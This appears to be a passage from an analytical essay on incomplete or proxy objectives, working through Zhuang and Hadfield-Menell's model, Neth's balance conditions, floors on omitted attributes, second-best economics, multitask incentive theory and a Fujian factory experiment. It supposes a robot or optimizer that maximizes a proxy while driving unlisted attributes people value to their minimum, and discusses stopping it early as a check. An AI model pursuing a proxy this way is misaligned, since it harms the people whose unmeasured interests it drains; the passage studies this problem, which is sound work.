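One of the two conditions Neth proposes to replace compactness is *Minimal Balance*, which holds if, in every feasible state with the highest value, at least one omitted attribute is above its lowest possible level. By Theorem 1, all omitted attributes are at their lowest levels in the robot's final state, so under Minimal Balance that state cannot have the highest value.

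The two-attribute world passes this test, because the best state has y at 3.32. But Minimal Balance can fail in a compact world. Suppose 2^(x+3) + 2^y ≤ 20, neither attribute can be negative, people value x + 2y and the proxy is y. Raising x now uses eight times as much of the limit of 20, and people care about x half as much as about y. The best feasible state has x at zero and y at about 3.58, which is also where a robot maximizing y will finish. The incomplete objective is harmless here because raising x isn't worth the y that would be lost.

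Minimal Balance is a weak condition, though, because it establishes only that people could have done better. It also holds from (2, 2), where the robot leaves them better off.

*Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute starts above its lowest possible level, and every feasible state with that attribute at its lowest is worse than the starting state. Theorem 1 then guarantees that the robot ends in a worse state than it started in. In the two-attribute world, the highest possible utility with y at zero is 4.25. Actual Balance therefore holds from (3, 3), which has utility 6, and fails from (2, 2), which has utility 4. It predicts the outcome correctly in both cases. It also still works with the sigmoid, because it depends only on which of two states is better, not on how much better.

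Neth argues that the condition is plausible using the example of a university department that maximizes its publication count. A larger output might be worth some loss of significance per paper, but no number of trivial papers would make up for losing significance altogether. He expects many situations to be like this because the status quo is at least somewhat well-rounded.

Actual Balance nearly assumes what it is meant to prove. It amounts to the claim that every place the robot could end up is worse than the present, and Theorem 1 adds only that the robot will end up in one of them. But it does turn a question about infinite sets into one that people can argue about, here whether claimants would swap the ordinary office for the best possible office that never checks a decision. They probably wouldn't if the queue were short, but some might if there were a two-year backlog.

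Optimization can also end in a loss when the condition doesn't hold. In the recommendation example, suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 2 and diversity and well-being at 6, for a value of 16. If well-being alone falls to zero, the other three attributes can reach 5.77 each, for a higher value of 17.32. The same goes for diversity, so Actual Balance fails. But the system reduces both to zero and finishes at 14.14. People may well be able to do without any one of the omitted attributes but not without all of them. To guarantee a loss, it would be enough to require that the start is better than every feasible state in which *all* the omitted attributes are at their lowest, since the system can settle only in those states.

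### How much is lost, and when

Neth separates two measures of the damage. *Ideal proxy loss* is the value of the best feasible state minus the value of the robot's final state, about 2.40 in the two-attribute world. *Actual proxy loss* is the value of the starting state minus the value of the final state, which is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2). Ideal proxy loss is the most value worth giving up to get a complete objective. If finding out how much beauty there is, and how much it matters, uses up less than 2.40 in value, doing so is better than maximizing happiness alone.

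All of these results concern the long run and do not cover speed. A robot might take a week or a century to reach its final state, and outside events might keep it from getting there. Stopping early could therefore avoid the loss entirely. In the recommendation example, an operator who stopped the system when diversity and well-being reached 5 would have reached the best possible state.

Neth considers a policy of this kind, which he calls "chill optimization". People let the optimizer run, stop it when things start getting worse, look for a better proxy and begin again. This requires less knowledge than the original paper's remedies, which are a robot that leaves omitted attributes unchanged and a person who keeps revising the proxy. But someone still has to notice when the optimizer starts doing harm, which can be difficult because its effects may arrive late, things may be getting worse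 for unrelated reasons, and the declining attributes are often ones that nobody could measure.

### Whether the model assumes its conclusion

The most common complaint about Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in online discussions and in the NeurIPS reviews, concerns its assumption that cost rises with every attribute, which guarantees trade-offs from the start. One reviewer wrote that the assumptions of strict increase "are doing a lot of work". In the reviewer's paraphrase of Theorem 1, if moving in some direction always makes more available in the others, an optimal agent moves as far as it can in that direction. Another reviewer thought it obvious that a robot with only part of the objective could leave its user much worse off.

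The model allows some improvements that help everyone, so critics who claim it rules them out overstate the problem. A state that uses less than the available resource leaves room to raise every attribute at once. For example, the world that starts at (2, 2) could move to (3, 3) without harming anything. A better claims form that lets staff work faster is harder to fit in, because it changes the cost function, which the model holds fixed.

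The assumption does exclude omitted attributes that help the proxy. Suppose the claims manager has cut checking to nothing and conversation to 3 hours, which leaves 97 hours for deciding claims and rest. Staff close four claims per hour of deciding if they get at least 10 hours of rest in total, and the rate drops by 0.1 for every hour of rest below that. With 10 hours of rest, the office closes 348 claims a day. With 5, the lowest possible level, staff have more time to decide claims but close only 322 because they are tired. A manager who wants to close as many claims as possible therefore leaves rest at 10, even if no rule requires it and the manager doesn't care about the staff. Attributes that tend to rise and fall together can protect one another in the same way.

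Yet the proof of Theorem 1 deals with one omitted attribute at a time. It assumes that cost rises with that attribute and that the optimizer can lower it without lowering anything in the proxy, but the other omitted attributes don't have to meet these conditions. A weaker theorem therefore holds despite the objection. Any omitted attribute that meets both conditions will end at its lowest possible level. In the office with tired staff, rest stays at 10 hours, but checking still falls to zero.

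Another reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper objected that the robot can do anything, whereas engineers build systems for limited tasks and test them before use. For example, scheduling software that sets only the times of breaks cannot shorten a conversation with a claimant, but it can if it also sets how many claimants each member of staff sees in an hour.

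## What protecting one omitted attribute does to the others

In the claims office, setting a minimum for checking time took 20 hours from conversation and rest when the manager had a target, but took nothing from them when the manager had already cut both to the limit. The effect of protecting one omitted attribute therefore depends on how far the optimizer has already cut the others.

### When the other attributes have nothing left to lose

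Neth's world of two attributes can be extended to three. A state is possible if 2^x + 2^y + 2^z ≤ 20 and no attribute is below zero. Value is x + y + z and the proxy is x. The world starts at (2, 2, 2), which has a value of 6 and uses 12 of the 20 units. If no floor protects y or z, an optimizer that maximizes x drives both to zero, as Theorem 1 predicts. At zero they still use 2 units, which leaves 18 for 2^x, so x rises to about 4.17 and value falls to the same number.

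| Floors (illustration) | Final x | Final y | Final z | Final value | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.17 | 0 | 0 | 4.17 | −1.83 |
| y may not fall below 2 | 3.91 | 2 | 0 | 5.91 | −0.09 |
| Neither y nor z may fall below 2 | 3.58 | 2 | 2 | 7.58 | +1.58 |

The floor under y preserves 2 units of y and lowers x by 0.26 units compared with having no floor. Either way, z ends at zero. People are much better off than with no floor, but still slightly worse off than at the start, because the optimizer has used up all of z to raise x.

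With both floors, x and value each rise by 1.58. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this as Proposition 2. If the robot keeps every omitted attribute at its starting level, and the proxy scores the remaining attributes exactly as people would with the omitted ones at that level, then any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in value. They also say that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. Floors have the same difficulty, because someone has to know which attributes to list.

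The level of the floor matters too. The argument for Theorem 1 applies to a floor just as it does to a lowest possible level, so y always ends exactly at its floor. A floor at 1 gives a final value of 5.09. A floor at 3.25 gives 6.50, which is above the starting value even though z is still at zero. A single floor can therefore leave people better off than before, but in this example only if it is set above y's starting level.

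### The same floor under a target

Suppose the optimizer in this world has to reach x = 3.91 and then stop. That takes 15 of the 20 units and leaves 5 for y and z. If the optimizer takes equally from both, each ends at 1.32 and value is 6.55. If y has a floor of 2, it takes 4 of the 5 units, leaving 1 for z. That puts z at zero, and value is 5.91.

The final state is the same as in the second row of the table, where the floor raised value from 4.17 to 5.91 because a maximizer would otherwise have emptied both attributes. Here the floor lowers value from 6.55 to 5.91, because an optimizer with a target would otherwise have stopped with both attributes partly drained. An operator who runs a maximizer but means to switch it off when x reaches 3.91 is in the same position as one who gives the optimizer a target.

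So displacement is worst under moderate pressure. Adding a floor to one attribute doesn't reduce the others further if the optimizer has already reduced them as far as it can.

### How much of the drain moves

The targets so far have forced the optimizer to make up every unit that a floor takes back, but most managers have some choice. Suppose a manager can take hours from m unprotected attributes that all work alike. Taking d hours from each gives a total of D = md, which raises the manager's score by pD − qD²/2. Here p is the gain from the first hour, and q is how quickly the gain shrinks as the total grows, perhaps because the office is running out of claims to decide. Taking hours also requires effort, because staff and claimants resist, and they resist more as an attribute loses more hours. The effort for each attribute is (a/2)d², which grows faster than d, so the manager takes the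 same number of hours from each.

The manager's net gain is pmd − q(md)²/2 − m(a/2)d². Raising d slightly changes this at the rate m(p − qmd − ad), and the manager stops where the rate is zero, which gives

d = p/(a + qm).

Now head office protects one of the attributes completely. Only m − 1 remain exposed, and the manager takes p/(a + q(m − 1)) from each. This is larger than before by a factor of (a + qm)/(a + q(m − 1)), or 1 + q/(a + q(m − 1)). Each exposed attribute therefore loses an extra q/(a + q(m − 1)) hours for every hour that the floor restores. Adding this up over the m − 1 attributes gives the leakage rate:

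(m − 1)q/(a + (m − 1)q).

The floor on checking increases the drain on conversation because of q. When the floor returns hours to checking, the manager has fewer extra hours in total, so the next one is worth more, and the manager will accept more complaints about short conversations to get it. If q is zero, an extra hour is worth p however many the manager already has, so the drain on conversation is p/a with or without the floor, and the leakage rate is zero.

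A fixed quota is the other extreme. An extra hour is worth a great deal below the quota and nothing above it, so the manager replaces every hour that the floor restores. The leakage rate is therefore one, as it was for the manager who had to free 60 units and for the claims office with its target of 280. The rate also approaches one as a becomes small compared with q, which means the manager hardly cares which attribute supplies the hours.

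The exposed attributes also pick up more of the drain when there are more of them, because the manager can take a few minutes from each. If a and q are equal, one other exposed attribute picks up half of the drain, three pick up three-quarters and nine pick up nine-tenths.

### How harm concentrates on what is still exposed

In this example, p = 10, a = 1 and q = 1, and head office protects four omitted attributes one after another. The harm to people from each drain is d²/2, so the fifth hour taken from an attribute hurts more than the first. The last column shows the harm if the manager must instead find exactly 8 hours, however much effort that takes.

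| Floors (illustration) | Drain on each exposed attribute | Total drain | Leakage rate of the latest floor | Total harm | Total harm with a fixed quota of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 | – | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0.75 | 9.4 | 10.7 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 0.67 | 11.1 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 32 |
| 4 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | quota not met |

Every floor reduces the total drain, but each of the first three increases the harm. After the third floor, three attributes are safe and the fourth has lost 5 hours, which does more damage than a loss of 2 hours from each of the four did. The fourth floor removes all the harm. An official who judged floors by the results of the first three would have stopped before adding it.

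The result depends on how harm grows with the hours people lose. If each hour lost does the same harm, total harm is proportional to the total drain. The drain falls at every step, so every floor helps. If the first hour does most of the harm, concentrating the drain reduces harm further. Breaking a promise of confidentiality is an example, since a second leak does less harm than the first.

For harm of d²/2, total harm with m exposed attributes is mp²/(2(a + qm)²). The next floor raises it if

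(m − 1)(a + qm)² > m(a + q(m − 1))².

Multiplying out and cancelling terms leaves q²m(m − 1) > a². Whether the next floor raises harm therefore does not depend on p or on the overall scale of the harm. With a = q = 1 and four exposed attributes, the left side is 12 and the right side is 1, so the floor raises harm. For these values of a and q, the inequality fails only when one exposed attribute is left.

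If a is 4 instead, the right side is 16 and, by the rule, every floor should help. Harm does fall at each step, from 3.13 to 3.06, 2.78, 2 and then zero. The gains are small at first, and with a fifth omitted attribute exposed, the left side is 20 and the first floor raises harm from 3.09 to 3.13.

The longer the list of omitted attributes, the more of them head office must protect before total harm falls. The formula gives the same total harm for two different numbers of exposed attributes whenever their product is a²/q². If a = 4 and q = 1, that product is 16. With twelve omitted attributes, harm therefore falls below its original level only when fewer than 16/12 remain exposed, which means head office must protect at least eleven of the twelve.

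All this assumes that the exposed attributes have room to fall. In the earlier example with a = 1 and four attributes, suppose that none can lose more than 1.5 hours. The manager would like to take 2 hours from each but has already taken the full 1.5, so a floor under one attribute doesn't increase the loss from the other three. If the limit is 2.2 hours, the first floor raises the loss from each of the other three only from 2 hours to 2.2. The leakage rate is then 0.3 instead of 0.75, and harm falls from 8 to about 7.3. It is therefore worth finding out how much further the unprotected attributes can fall before imposing a floor.

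### What a floor has to save

A floor helps when the value it saves on the protected attribute is greater than the value people lose through displacement plus the value they lose because the proxy is lower. With a leakage rate of L, each hour that returns to the protected attribute takes L hours from the other omitted attributes and 1 − L hours from whatever the proxy counts. So the floor helps if the sensitivity of the protected attribute is greater than

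L × (sensitivity of the exposed attributes) + (1 − L) × (sensitivity of the proxy's own attribute),

where each sensitivity is an average over the hours that actually move.

The first floor in the table restores two hours to an attribute that had lost two, which prevents an average loss of 1 per hour. It also pushes the other three attributes from 2 hours lost to 2.5 each, where people lose an average of 2.25 for each further hour. Together, those three lose three-quarters of an hour for each hour restored, so the floor causes a loss of about 1.7 for every 1 it prevents. It therefore does harm even if nobody cares about the proxy.

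People usually do care about the manager's score. In the same example, the score before effort is 48 with no floors, 46.9 with one, 44.4 with two, 37.5 with three and zero with four. Four floors end the harm by ending the activity that produces the score. If each point is worth 0.1 to people, they do best with four floors, second best with none, and worse with one, two or three. If each point is worth 0.2, they do best with no floors, because the points are then worth 9.6 and the harm is 8.

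Sensitivity also suggests which attributes to leave exposed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an *efficient* robot, which takes from omitted attributes only what it needs to raise the proxy. By Theorem 3, if the proxy covers the attributes with the highest sensitivities and scores them as people would, small gains in the proxy are gains for people, because the robot moves resources from where they matter less to where they matter more. The guarantee covers only states near the starting point, since draining an attribute tends to raise its sensitivity. It also fails for a wasteful robot, which might destroy much of something people value for a tiny gain in the proxy. In that worst case, the only safe policy in their model is to switch the robot off at once.

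For floors, the corresponding advice is to protect the most sensitive attributes first and let displacement fall on the rest. Neth objects to remedies of this kind because they require someone to measure every attribute and its sensitivity, and anyone who could do that would have little need for a proxy. The objection is strong against a method that has to track sensitivities exactly as they change, but weaker against an office that only needs a rough ranking. Most people could say that a wrong decision on a claim matters more than a brusque conversation, though the ranking may become less clear if every conversation becomes brusque.

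### The theory of the second best

Economists encountered a version of this problem in the 1950s. The standard theory of markets gives conditions for an efficient economy, such as every price being equal to the cost of producing one more unit. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956, reprinted in 1973), Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if something prevents one of these conditions from holding, meeting the others is in general no longer the best policy, even where it is possible. Many economists had assumed that governments should still meet as many of the others as they could. James Meade had already worked through several cases in detail, and Lipsey and Lancaster set out a general theory.

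The drain model shows why. Suppose people gain nothing from the proxy, so that the ideal drain on each omitted attribute is zero. With p = 10, a = q = 1 and four attributes, each attribute loses 2 hours and total harm is 8. Head office can protect only one of them. Protecting it completely raises harm to 9.4, but a floor that lets it lose up to about 1.6 hours lowers harm to 7.9, the least possible by acting on that attribute alone. The first minutes restored are the most valuable because they undo the most painful part of the drain. Later minutes are worth less, while the losses elsewhere keep growing. Any floor that allows a drain between 1.16 and 2 hours reduces harm, and a stricter one increases it.

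Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, retells an example from the original paper about a small country that produces good X and imports Y and Z at fixed prices. The country charges the same tariff on both imports, so people buy too much X and too little Y and Z. Suppose the government cannot change the tariff on Z. Abolishing the tariff on Y would encourage people to buy less X, which is good, but also less Z, which they already buy too little of. If Y is a substitute for both X and Z, the best tariff on Y is above zero and below the tariff on Z. If people tend to use Y with Z, the best policy is to subsidise Y. If they tend to use Y with X, the tariff on Y should be higher than the one on Z.

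The theorem applies to more than tariffs and prices. Lipsey and Lancaster remarked in a note that it is concerned with "all maximization problems not just with welfare theory", and the philosopher David Wiens takes up that remark in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (2019). Lipsey and Lancaster maximize a function of several variables, subject to a constraint on the values they can take together. The variables can stand for any attributes that trade off against one another. Wiens applies the theorem to political ideals such as freedom, equality and security. If a society cannot strike the ideal balance between two of them, it should not necessarily aim for the ideal balance between the others.

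Wiens also thinks political theorists have stretched the theorem too far by treating any obstacle to an ideal as a reason to change everything else. He argues that some kinds of constraint are no reason to do so. In the drain model, for example, when q is zero, the drain on one attribute has no effect on the others, so complete protection is still right for the attributes head office can reach.

### When correcting one thing at a time is safe

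Lipsey accepts Davis and Whinston's 1965 point that second-best problems disappear when parts of an economy have no influence on one another, but he doubts that it helps much because he knows of few, if any, demonstrated cases. Arnold Harberger argued in 1971 that a small policy change only matters for the distorted markets it affects, and that these would usually be few enough to study. Lipsey replied that, as a first approximation, nearly all markets are distorted, and that nobody can know how far a policy's effects spread without gathering evidence case by case. An office manager's problem is easier than a treasury's because the list of who draws on the same staff hours may be fairly short. But sharing those hours connects the attributes, so they are unlikely to be independent in an office where everyone does a bit of everything.

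Other economists looked for rules that are safe without complete knowledge. According to Kreickemeier and Raimondos-Møller (2006), the two most prominent rules for reforming tariffs are to cut all of them in proportion and to cut the highest to the level of the next highest (the concertina rule). Hatta (1977), in *A Recommendation for a Better Tariff Structure*, proved that the concertina rule raises welfare in a small country where tariffs are the only distortion, if three conditions hold. No good may be inferior (one that people buy less of as they grow richer). The good with the highest tariff must be a substitute for all the others, in both consumption and production. The same must be true of goods that the country does not trade.

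The concertina rule has a counterpart for floors, in which head office limits the drain on the worst-hit attribute and stops tightening when that drain is level with the next worst. If attributes matter equally to people, harm grows faster as drain grows, and the leakage rate is at most one, then each hour the floor restores is worth at least as much as each hour it displaces, and the floor displaces no more hours than it restores. The complete floor in the earlier table broke this rule because all four drains were equal, so there was no worst-hit attribute to limit. The counterpart is harder to apply than the original because tariff rates are published, while people have to estimate the harm from a drain on courtesy.

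The effect of cutting one tariff depends on how people substitute between goods. Lipsey points out that if people tend to use the import with the higher tariff together with the home-produced good, cutting that tariff when it is already close to the lower one reduces welfare. He also criticises a looser rule, that two small distortions are better than one large one. As a counterexample, he says that in a country whose people value X, Y and Z equally, 50% tariffs on both imports leave people worse off than a 100% tariff on one. By his own formula, the two 50% tariffs are better. He is right that the rule can fail, but one large tariff is better only when it replaces a pair of tariffs of about 800% or more each. At those rates, people buy so little of the taxed goods that raising a tariff further does little extra damage. For attributes, this corresponds to the case where optimization has already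 depleted the exposed ones almost completely.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng offered a different defence of piecemeal correction in 1977. He considered a government that does not know whether the best price in some market is now above or below the ideal one. If the damage from a wrong price grows faster the further it is from the best one, a step in the wrong direction loses more than a step in the right direction gains. Ng concluded that the government should keep to the ideal rule. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, replies that the argument works equally well from any starting point, so by the same reasoning a government that already has a 30% tax should leave it at 30%. He adds that the damage cannot keep growing faster forever, because a tax on peanuts can do no more damage once people have stopped buying them.

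Lipsey's own example has three goods that matter equally to people and cost the same to produce. If a 10% tax on Y is permanent, removing any tax on Z of up to 9.6% makes people worse off, and the best tax on Z is 4.6%. If the tax on Y is 100%, the same is true of any tax on Z of up to 61%, and the best tax is about 26%. Lipsey concludes that following the ideal rule one market at a time can be seriously harmful, but these figures show only whether people end up worse off, not by how much. In his model, people's welfare is the sum of the three quantities, each raised to the same power, and a power of one-third reproduces his figures. With that power, removing the best tax on Z costs people about 1% of their income when the tax on Y is 100%, and less than a twentieth of 1% when it is 10%. In both cases, the tax on Y does far more damage than removing the tax on Z.

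The results are worse in the earlier drain example, where the first floor raised harm by 17%, or by a third with a fixed quota. An optimizer that seeks out hours behaves differently from shoppers who drift from one good to another, and the closer its objective is to a quota, the more harm a partial correction can do.

Proportional cuts avoid most of these difficulties. If head office could halve all four drains in the example, harm would fall from 8 to 2, whichever attribute the manager preferred to cut. Lipsey grants that the proportional rule, unlike almost all the others, needs no assumptions about substitution. He asks how anyone would measure an equal reduction across distortions of different kinds, such as a tax and a monopoly. In an office, checking, conversation and rest can all be measured in hours, but someone still has to know about every drain to halve it.

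## Attributes that substitute for one another and attributes that move together

So far, cutting conversation has changed the manager's interest in cutting rest only by adding to the hours the manager already has. One cut can also directly make another easier or harder. A checker who finds an error has to ring the claimant to explain it, so an office that stops checking has fewer calls to make, and conversation becomes easier to cut. But staff who have just lost their breaks may refuse to hurry claimants off the phone.

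Economists call goods substitutes when one can replace the other and complements when people want them together. Applied to attributes, the words can describe either what the optimizer does or what people value, and the two are easy to confuse. For the optimizer, attributes are substitutes if reducing one makes reducing the other less attractive, and complements if it makes it more attractive. In people's values, attributes are substitutes if plenty of one makes up for a lack of the other, and complements if one is worth little without the other. Accuracy and conversation could be substitutes for a manager trying to free up staff hours but complements in people's values, since a correct decision does little for a claimant who didn't understand it and misses the deadline for sending documents.

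### When one cut makes the next one easier

Suppose that draining two attributes by dᵢ and dⱼ adds b·dᵢ·dⱼ to the manager's effort in the drain model, for every pair. If b is positive, the cuts get in each other's way. If b is negative, each makes the other easier. The manager now stops taking hours from attribute i when

p − qD − adᵢ − b(D − dᵢ) = 0.

All the attributes work alike, so the drains are equal and D = md, which gives

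d = p/(a + q + (m − 1)(q + b)).

Protecting one attribute replaces m − 1 with m − 2. The leakage rate, worked out as before, is

(m − 1)(q + b)/(a + q + (m − 2)(q + b)).

The denominator is positive whenever the manager has a best plan, so the leakage rate has the same sign as q + b. Cuts that make each other easier therefore stop displacement only if b is negative enough to outweigh q.

With p = 10, a = 4, q = 1, b = −2 and four exposed attributes, each attribute loses 5 hours. A floor under one of them reduces the loss for each of the other three from 5 hours to 3.33. The floor therefore restores 5 hours to the protected attribute and a total of 5 to the other three, so the leakage rate is −1.

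This example is generous. When all four attributes lose 5 hours, cutting them together saves more effort than cutting them separately takes, so the total effort of neglect is negative. That makes sense only if the manager gains something from the neglect itself, such as having less to supervise. If total effort cannot be negative, b must be at least −4/3. At b = −4/3, the first floor lowers the drain on the others only from 2.5 hours to 2.3, and the leakage rate is about −0.23.

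A fixed quota removes even this benefit, because the leakage rate is then one for any value of b. Without a quota, the rate is also one when b equals a, because the effort depends only on the total number of hours taken, so the manager doesn't care where they come from.

### What people lose from a partial list

The effect on people depends on how they value the attributes in combination. At one extreme, an hour lost from any attribute does the same harm, so losses add up. At the other, value depends only on the worst-off attribute, as when a service is only as good as its weakest part. The table applies both valuations to the example above and to the earlier one, with a = q = 1 and b = 0, in which the attributes are substitutes from the manager's point of view.

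| Floors (illustration) | Substitutes for the manager: total loss | Substitutes for the manager: greatest loss | Complements for the manager: total loss | Complements for the manager: greatest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 20 | 5 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Partial protection makes things worse in only one of the four columns, where the attributes are substitutes for the manager and complements in people's values. In that column, every floor except the last increases the greatest loss. If losses add up instead, partial floors can help. If the attributes are complements for the manager, every floor reduces both the greatest loss and the total loss.

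The bad combination is probably common in offices. Attributes draw on the same working hours, so they are substitutes for whoever allocates those hours, while a claimant needs several things to go right at once.

### Why a fixed wage can be the best incentive

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) reached a similar conclusion about pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* models an employer who wants several things from a worker but cannot see how the worker divides their effort. The employer has only noisy measures of some of the results, and pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit measured. The worker puts effort into each task until the extra pay no longer makes up for the added tiredness or lost leisure. If the worker dislikes risk, the employer must pay more on average when rates are high, because pay then depends more on luck.

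Their main example is teachers' pay. Tests can measure basic skills but not, they assume, higher-order thinking, which teachers teach to some extent without a bonus. If the measure of basic skills has no noise, the best rate to pay for it is

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂.

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking skills, respectively. C₁₂ measures how much the cost of further effort on one rises with effort on the other, and C₂₂ measures how quickly the cost of further effort on thinking skills rises as the teacher does more of it. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort on thinking skills the teacher gives up for each unit added to basic skills.

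Suppose B₁ is 10 and B₂ is 12. If the teacher gives up half a unit of effort on thinking skills for each unit added to basic skills, the best rate is 4. If the teacher gives up a whole unit, the best rate is −2, so the school should discourage measured performance. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that if teachers can lower their own test results at no cost, a school in this position should pay no bonus, even for a desirable result that is measured perfectly. If each unit of work on basic skills instead adds half a unit on thinking skills, the best rate is 16, which is more than basic skills are worth alone.

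This formula includes interactions in the worker's costs but not in the employer's benefits, a difference Holmstrom and Milgrom stress. The worker's costs correspond to what the optimizer can do, and the employer's benefits to what people value. But B₁ and B₂ are the values at the effort levels the worker ends up choosing. If thinking skills are worth little without basic skills, a change in one changes the value of the other, so interactions in what people value still affect the best rate indirectly.

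For most of the paper they assume that the worker's cost depends only on total effort (b = a in the drain model) and that people don't mind working up to some limit. A home contractor on a fixed wage will therefore work up to that limit and divide the hours as the homeowner asks. Suppose the homeowner offers a bonus for finishing on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. An hour spent on speed takes the contractor the same effort as an hour spent on care, but only speed earns a bonus, so all the hours go to speed, however small the bonus. If the job is worthless without any care, the best contract has no bonus.

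Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why completion bonuses are rare in home remodelling but common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality more easily. They acknowledge that frequent design changes, which would nullify a bonus clause, could also explain it. Their argument works for people because a person may do decent work without a bonus. Weakening the incentives of a program whose only aim is its proxy objective would not make it maintain the omitted attributes, though it may degrade them less.

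### Forbidding the alternatives

An employer can encourage a task by paying more for it or by removing whatever competes with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom study the second method by considering an employee who can spend working hours on personal business. The employer can forbid an activity but cannot limit the time spent on it. For example, a ban on personal phone calls is easier to enforce than a rule limiting them to 2% of the day.

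In a hypothetical case, an hour of selling is worth 10 to the firm, and t hours of personal business are worth 14t − t² to the salesperson. With a commission of 8 an hour, the salesperson spends 3 hours on personal business, because the next hour would be worth less than the commission. Those 3 hours are worth 33 to the salesperson and cost the firm 30 in lost sales, so allowing them produces a net gain. With a commission of 2, the salesperson spends 6 hours on personal business, which are worth 48 and cost 60 in lost sales, so the firm should ban it. The ban becomes worthwhile when the commission falls below 6.

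The general result is that workers with stronger performance pay should have more freedom. Where performance is hard to measure, a high commission mostly rewards luck, so the firm should pay a low one and forbid more personal activities. Holmstrom and Milgrom see the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a possible response to this problem. The firm may also be right to ban one personal activity and allow another that is worth less for any given amount of time, because workers would spend too long on the first.

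In their model, banning one personal activity does not move time to the others. The salesperson spends time on each activity until another hour of it is worth no more than the commission from an hour of selling. The ban doesn't change the commission, so all the freed time goes to selling. This zero leakage depends on selling paying the same rate for every hour. If the salesperson had a sales target and earned nothing beyond it, the freed hours would go to whatever personal activities the firm had not banned.

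Employers can also stop tasks from competing for the same person's time by giving them to different people. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer divides many small tasks between two identical workers. The best arrangement gives one worker the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives. The other does the tasks that are hardest to measure, with weaker incentives and less total effort. The claims office could similarly have separate staff check decisions, so that people whose pay depends on closed claims couldn't take time away from checking. But this wouldn't protect careful reading, because the person who decides a claim also decides how carefully to read it.

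### Clock factories in Fujian

In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) tested the basic prediction that rewarding quantity lowers quality. They ran nine sessions between 2009 and 2012 with 126 workers at five factories in the Chinese province of Fujian. The workers packed clocks and alarm devices, fitted parts into clock modules or did similar work. Managers recorded how much each worker produced, but they inspected at most 5% of the units for quality and did not trace defects to individual workers. The researchers hired inspectors to check every unit in secret, so workers had no reason to think anyone was watching quality more closely than usual.

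A session typically lasted three days. After a baseline round, half the workers got a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target that averaged 24% above normal output. The others got a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. In the next round the groups swapped. The bonuses added about 40% to base pay.

Compared with the baseline, output per hour rose by about 26% with the bonus and by about 9% with the encouraging letter alone. Out of every thousand mistakes that workers could have made, they made about 9 in the baseline round, 12 with the letter and 16 with the bonus. The difference between the letter and the bonus is just short of statistical significance by the usual standard (p = 0.06). A regression that compares each worker with themselves shows a clearer difference, and the main result is that the bonus raised the defect rate by 72% relative to the letter.

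That percentage is hard to interpret. The regression uses the logarithm of the defect rate, which is undefined for the quarter of hours with no defects, so the researchers added one ten-millionth to every rate. As a result, a rise from zero to 1% counts about five times as much as a rise from 1% to 10%. They report similar results with other adjustments and with the plain defect rate, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

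The results also varied with how workers were usually paid. For workers who normally earned a flat hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 50% over the baseline, compared with 21% for the letter, but the defect rate also rose. For workers who already earned a piece rate, the bonus raised output by only 5%, and defects did not rise significantly. In the published article of the same title, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) likewise report a statistically significant loss of quality only among workers on a flat wage.

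One explanation is that piece-rate workers were already producing about as much as they could, so a further reward had little room to raise their output. But the researchers did not assign the pay systems at random. Pay systems differed by factory, as did products and tasks, and these or other differences between the factories could have contributed to the result.

The encouraging letter raised output without a statistically significant rise in defects in the same regression, which suggests that flat-wage workers could produce somewhat more before they had to sacrifice quality. Even with the bonus, output rose by more than quality fell, so the factories produced more good units overall. Whether the trade was worth making depends on how much harm a faulty alarm does to its buyer, which the experiment didn't measure.

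Evidence from other workplaces, including hospitals and schools, is mixed. Hong and his co-authors think one reason is that workers in many earlier studies knew someone could see the quality of their work, even if it earned no bonus. An earlier experiment in one of the same factories found no loss of quality on tasks where managers could see it. The researchers suggest that employers who cannot pay for every part of a job should at least try to observe the unpaid parts, and perhaps publish the results. This might give the same protection as a floor without anyone having to choose the floor's level, but only for attributes someone has thought to observe.

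### Attributes that are hard to pull apart

In the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, the robot can move hours, attention or money from any attribute to any other, as long as it stays within the resource limit. One reply is that optimizers seldom have this freedom. They choose actions, and there are usually far fewer actions than attributes, so each action changes many attributes at once. Among the changes that are easy to make, many of the things people value rise and fall together.

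Suppose that the claims manager controls only the length of appointments. Shorter appointments close more claims, but they leave less time for conversation and cause staff to miss facts, which lowers accuracy. A minimum standard for accuracy then protects conversation too, though no rule mentions it. If a manager has three independent ways of changing the office, and head office holds fixed three attributes that respond differently to them, the manager can't change anything, however many other attributes people value. Each attribute added to the list makes it harder for the optimizer to lower an unlisted one, because it rules out some of the actions that would leave the listed attributes unchanged.

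The protection weakens as the optimizer becomes more capable, even if the floor and the attributes stay the same. Suppose the manager buys software that finds the missing facts in other government records. Short appointments no longer lower accuracy, so a floor under accuracy stops protecting conversation. In the drain model, b has risen from a negative number towards zero. With a = 4, q = 1 and four attributes, the leakage rate is −1 when b is −2, changes sign when b passes −1, and is about 0.43 when b is zero.

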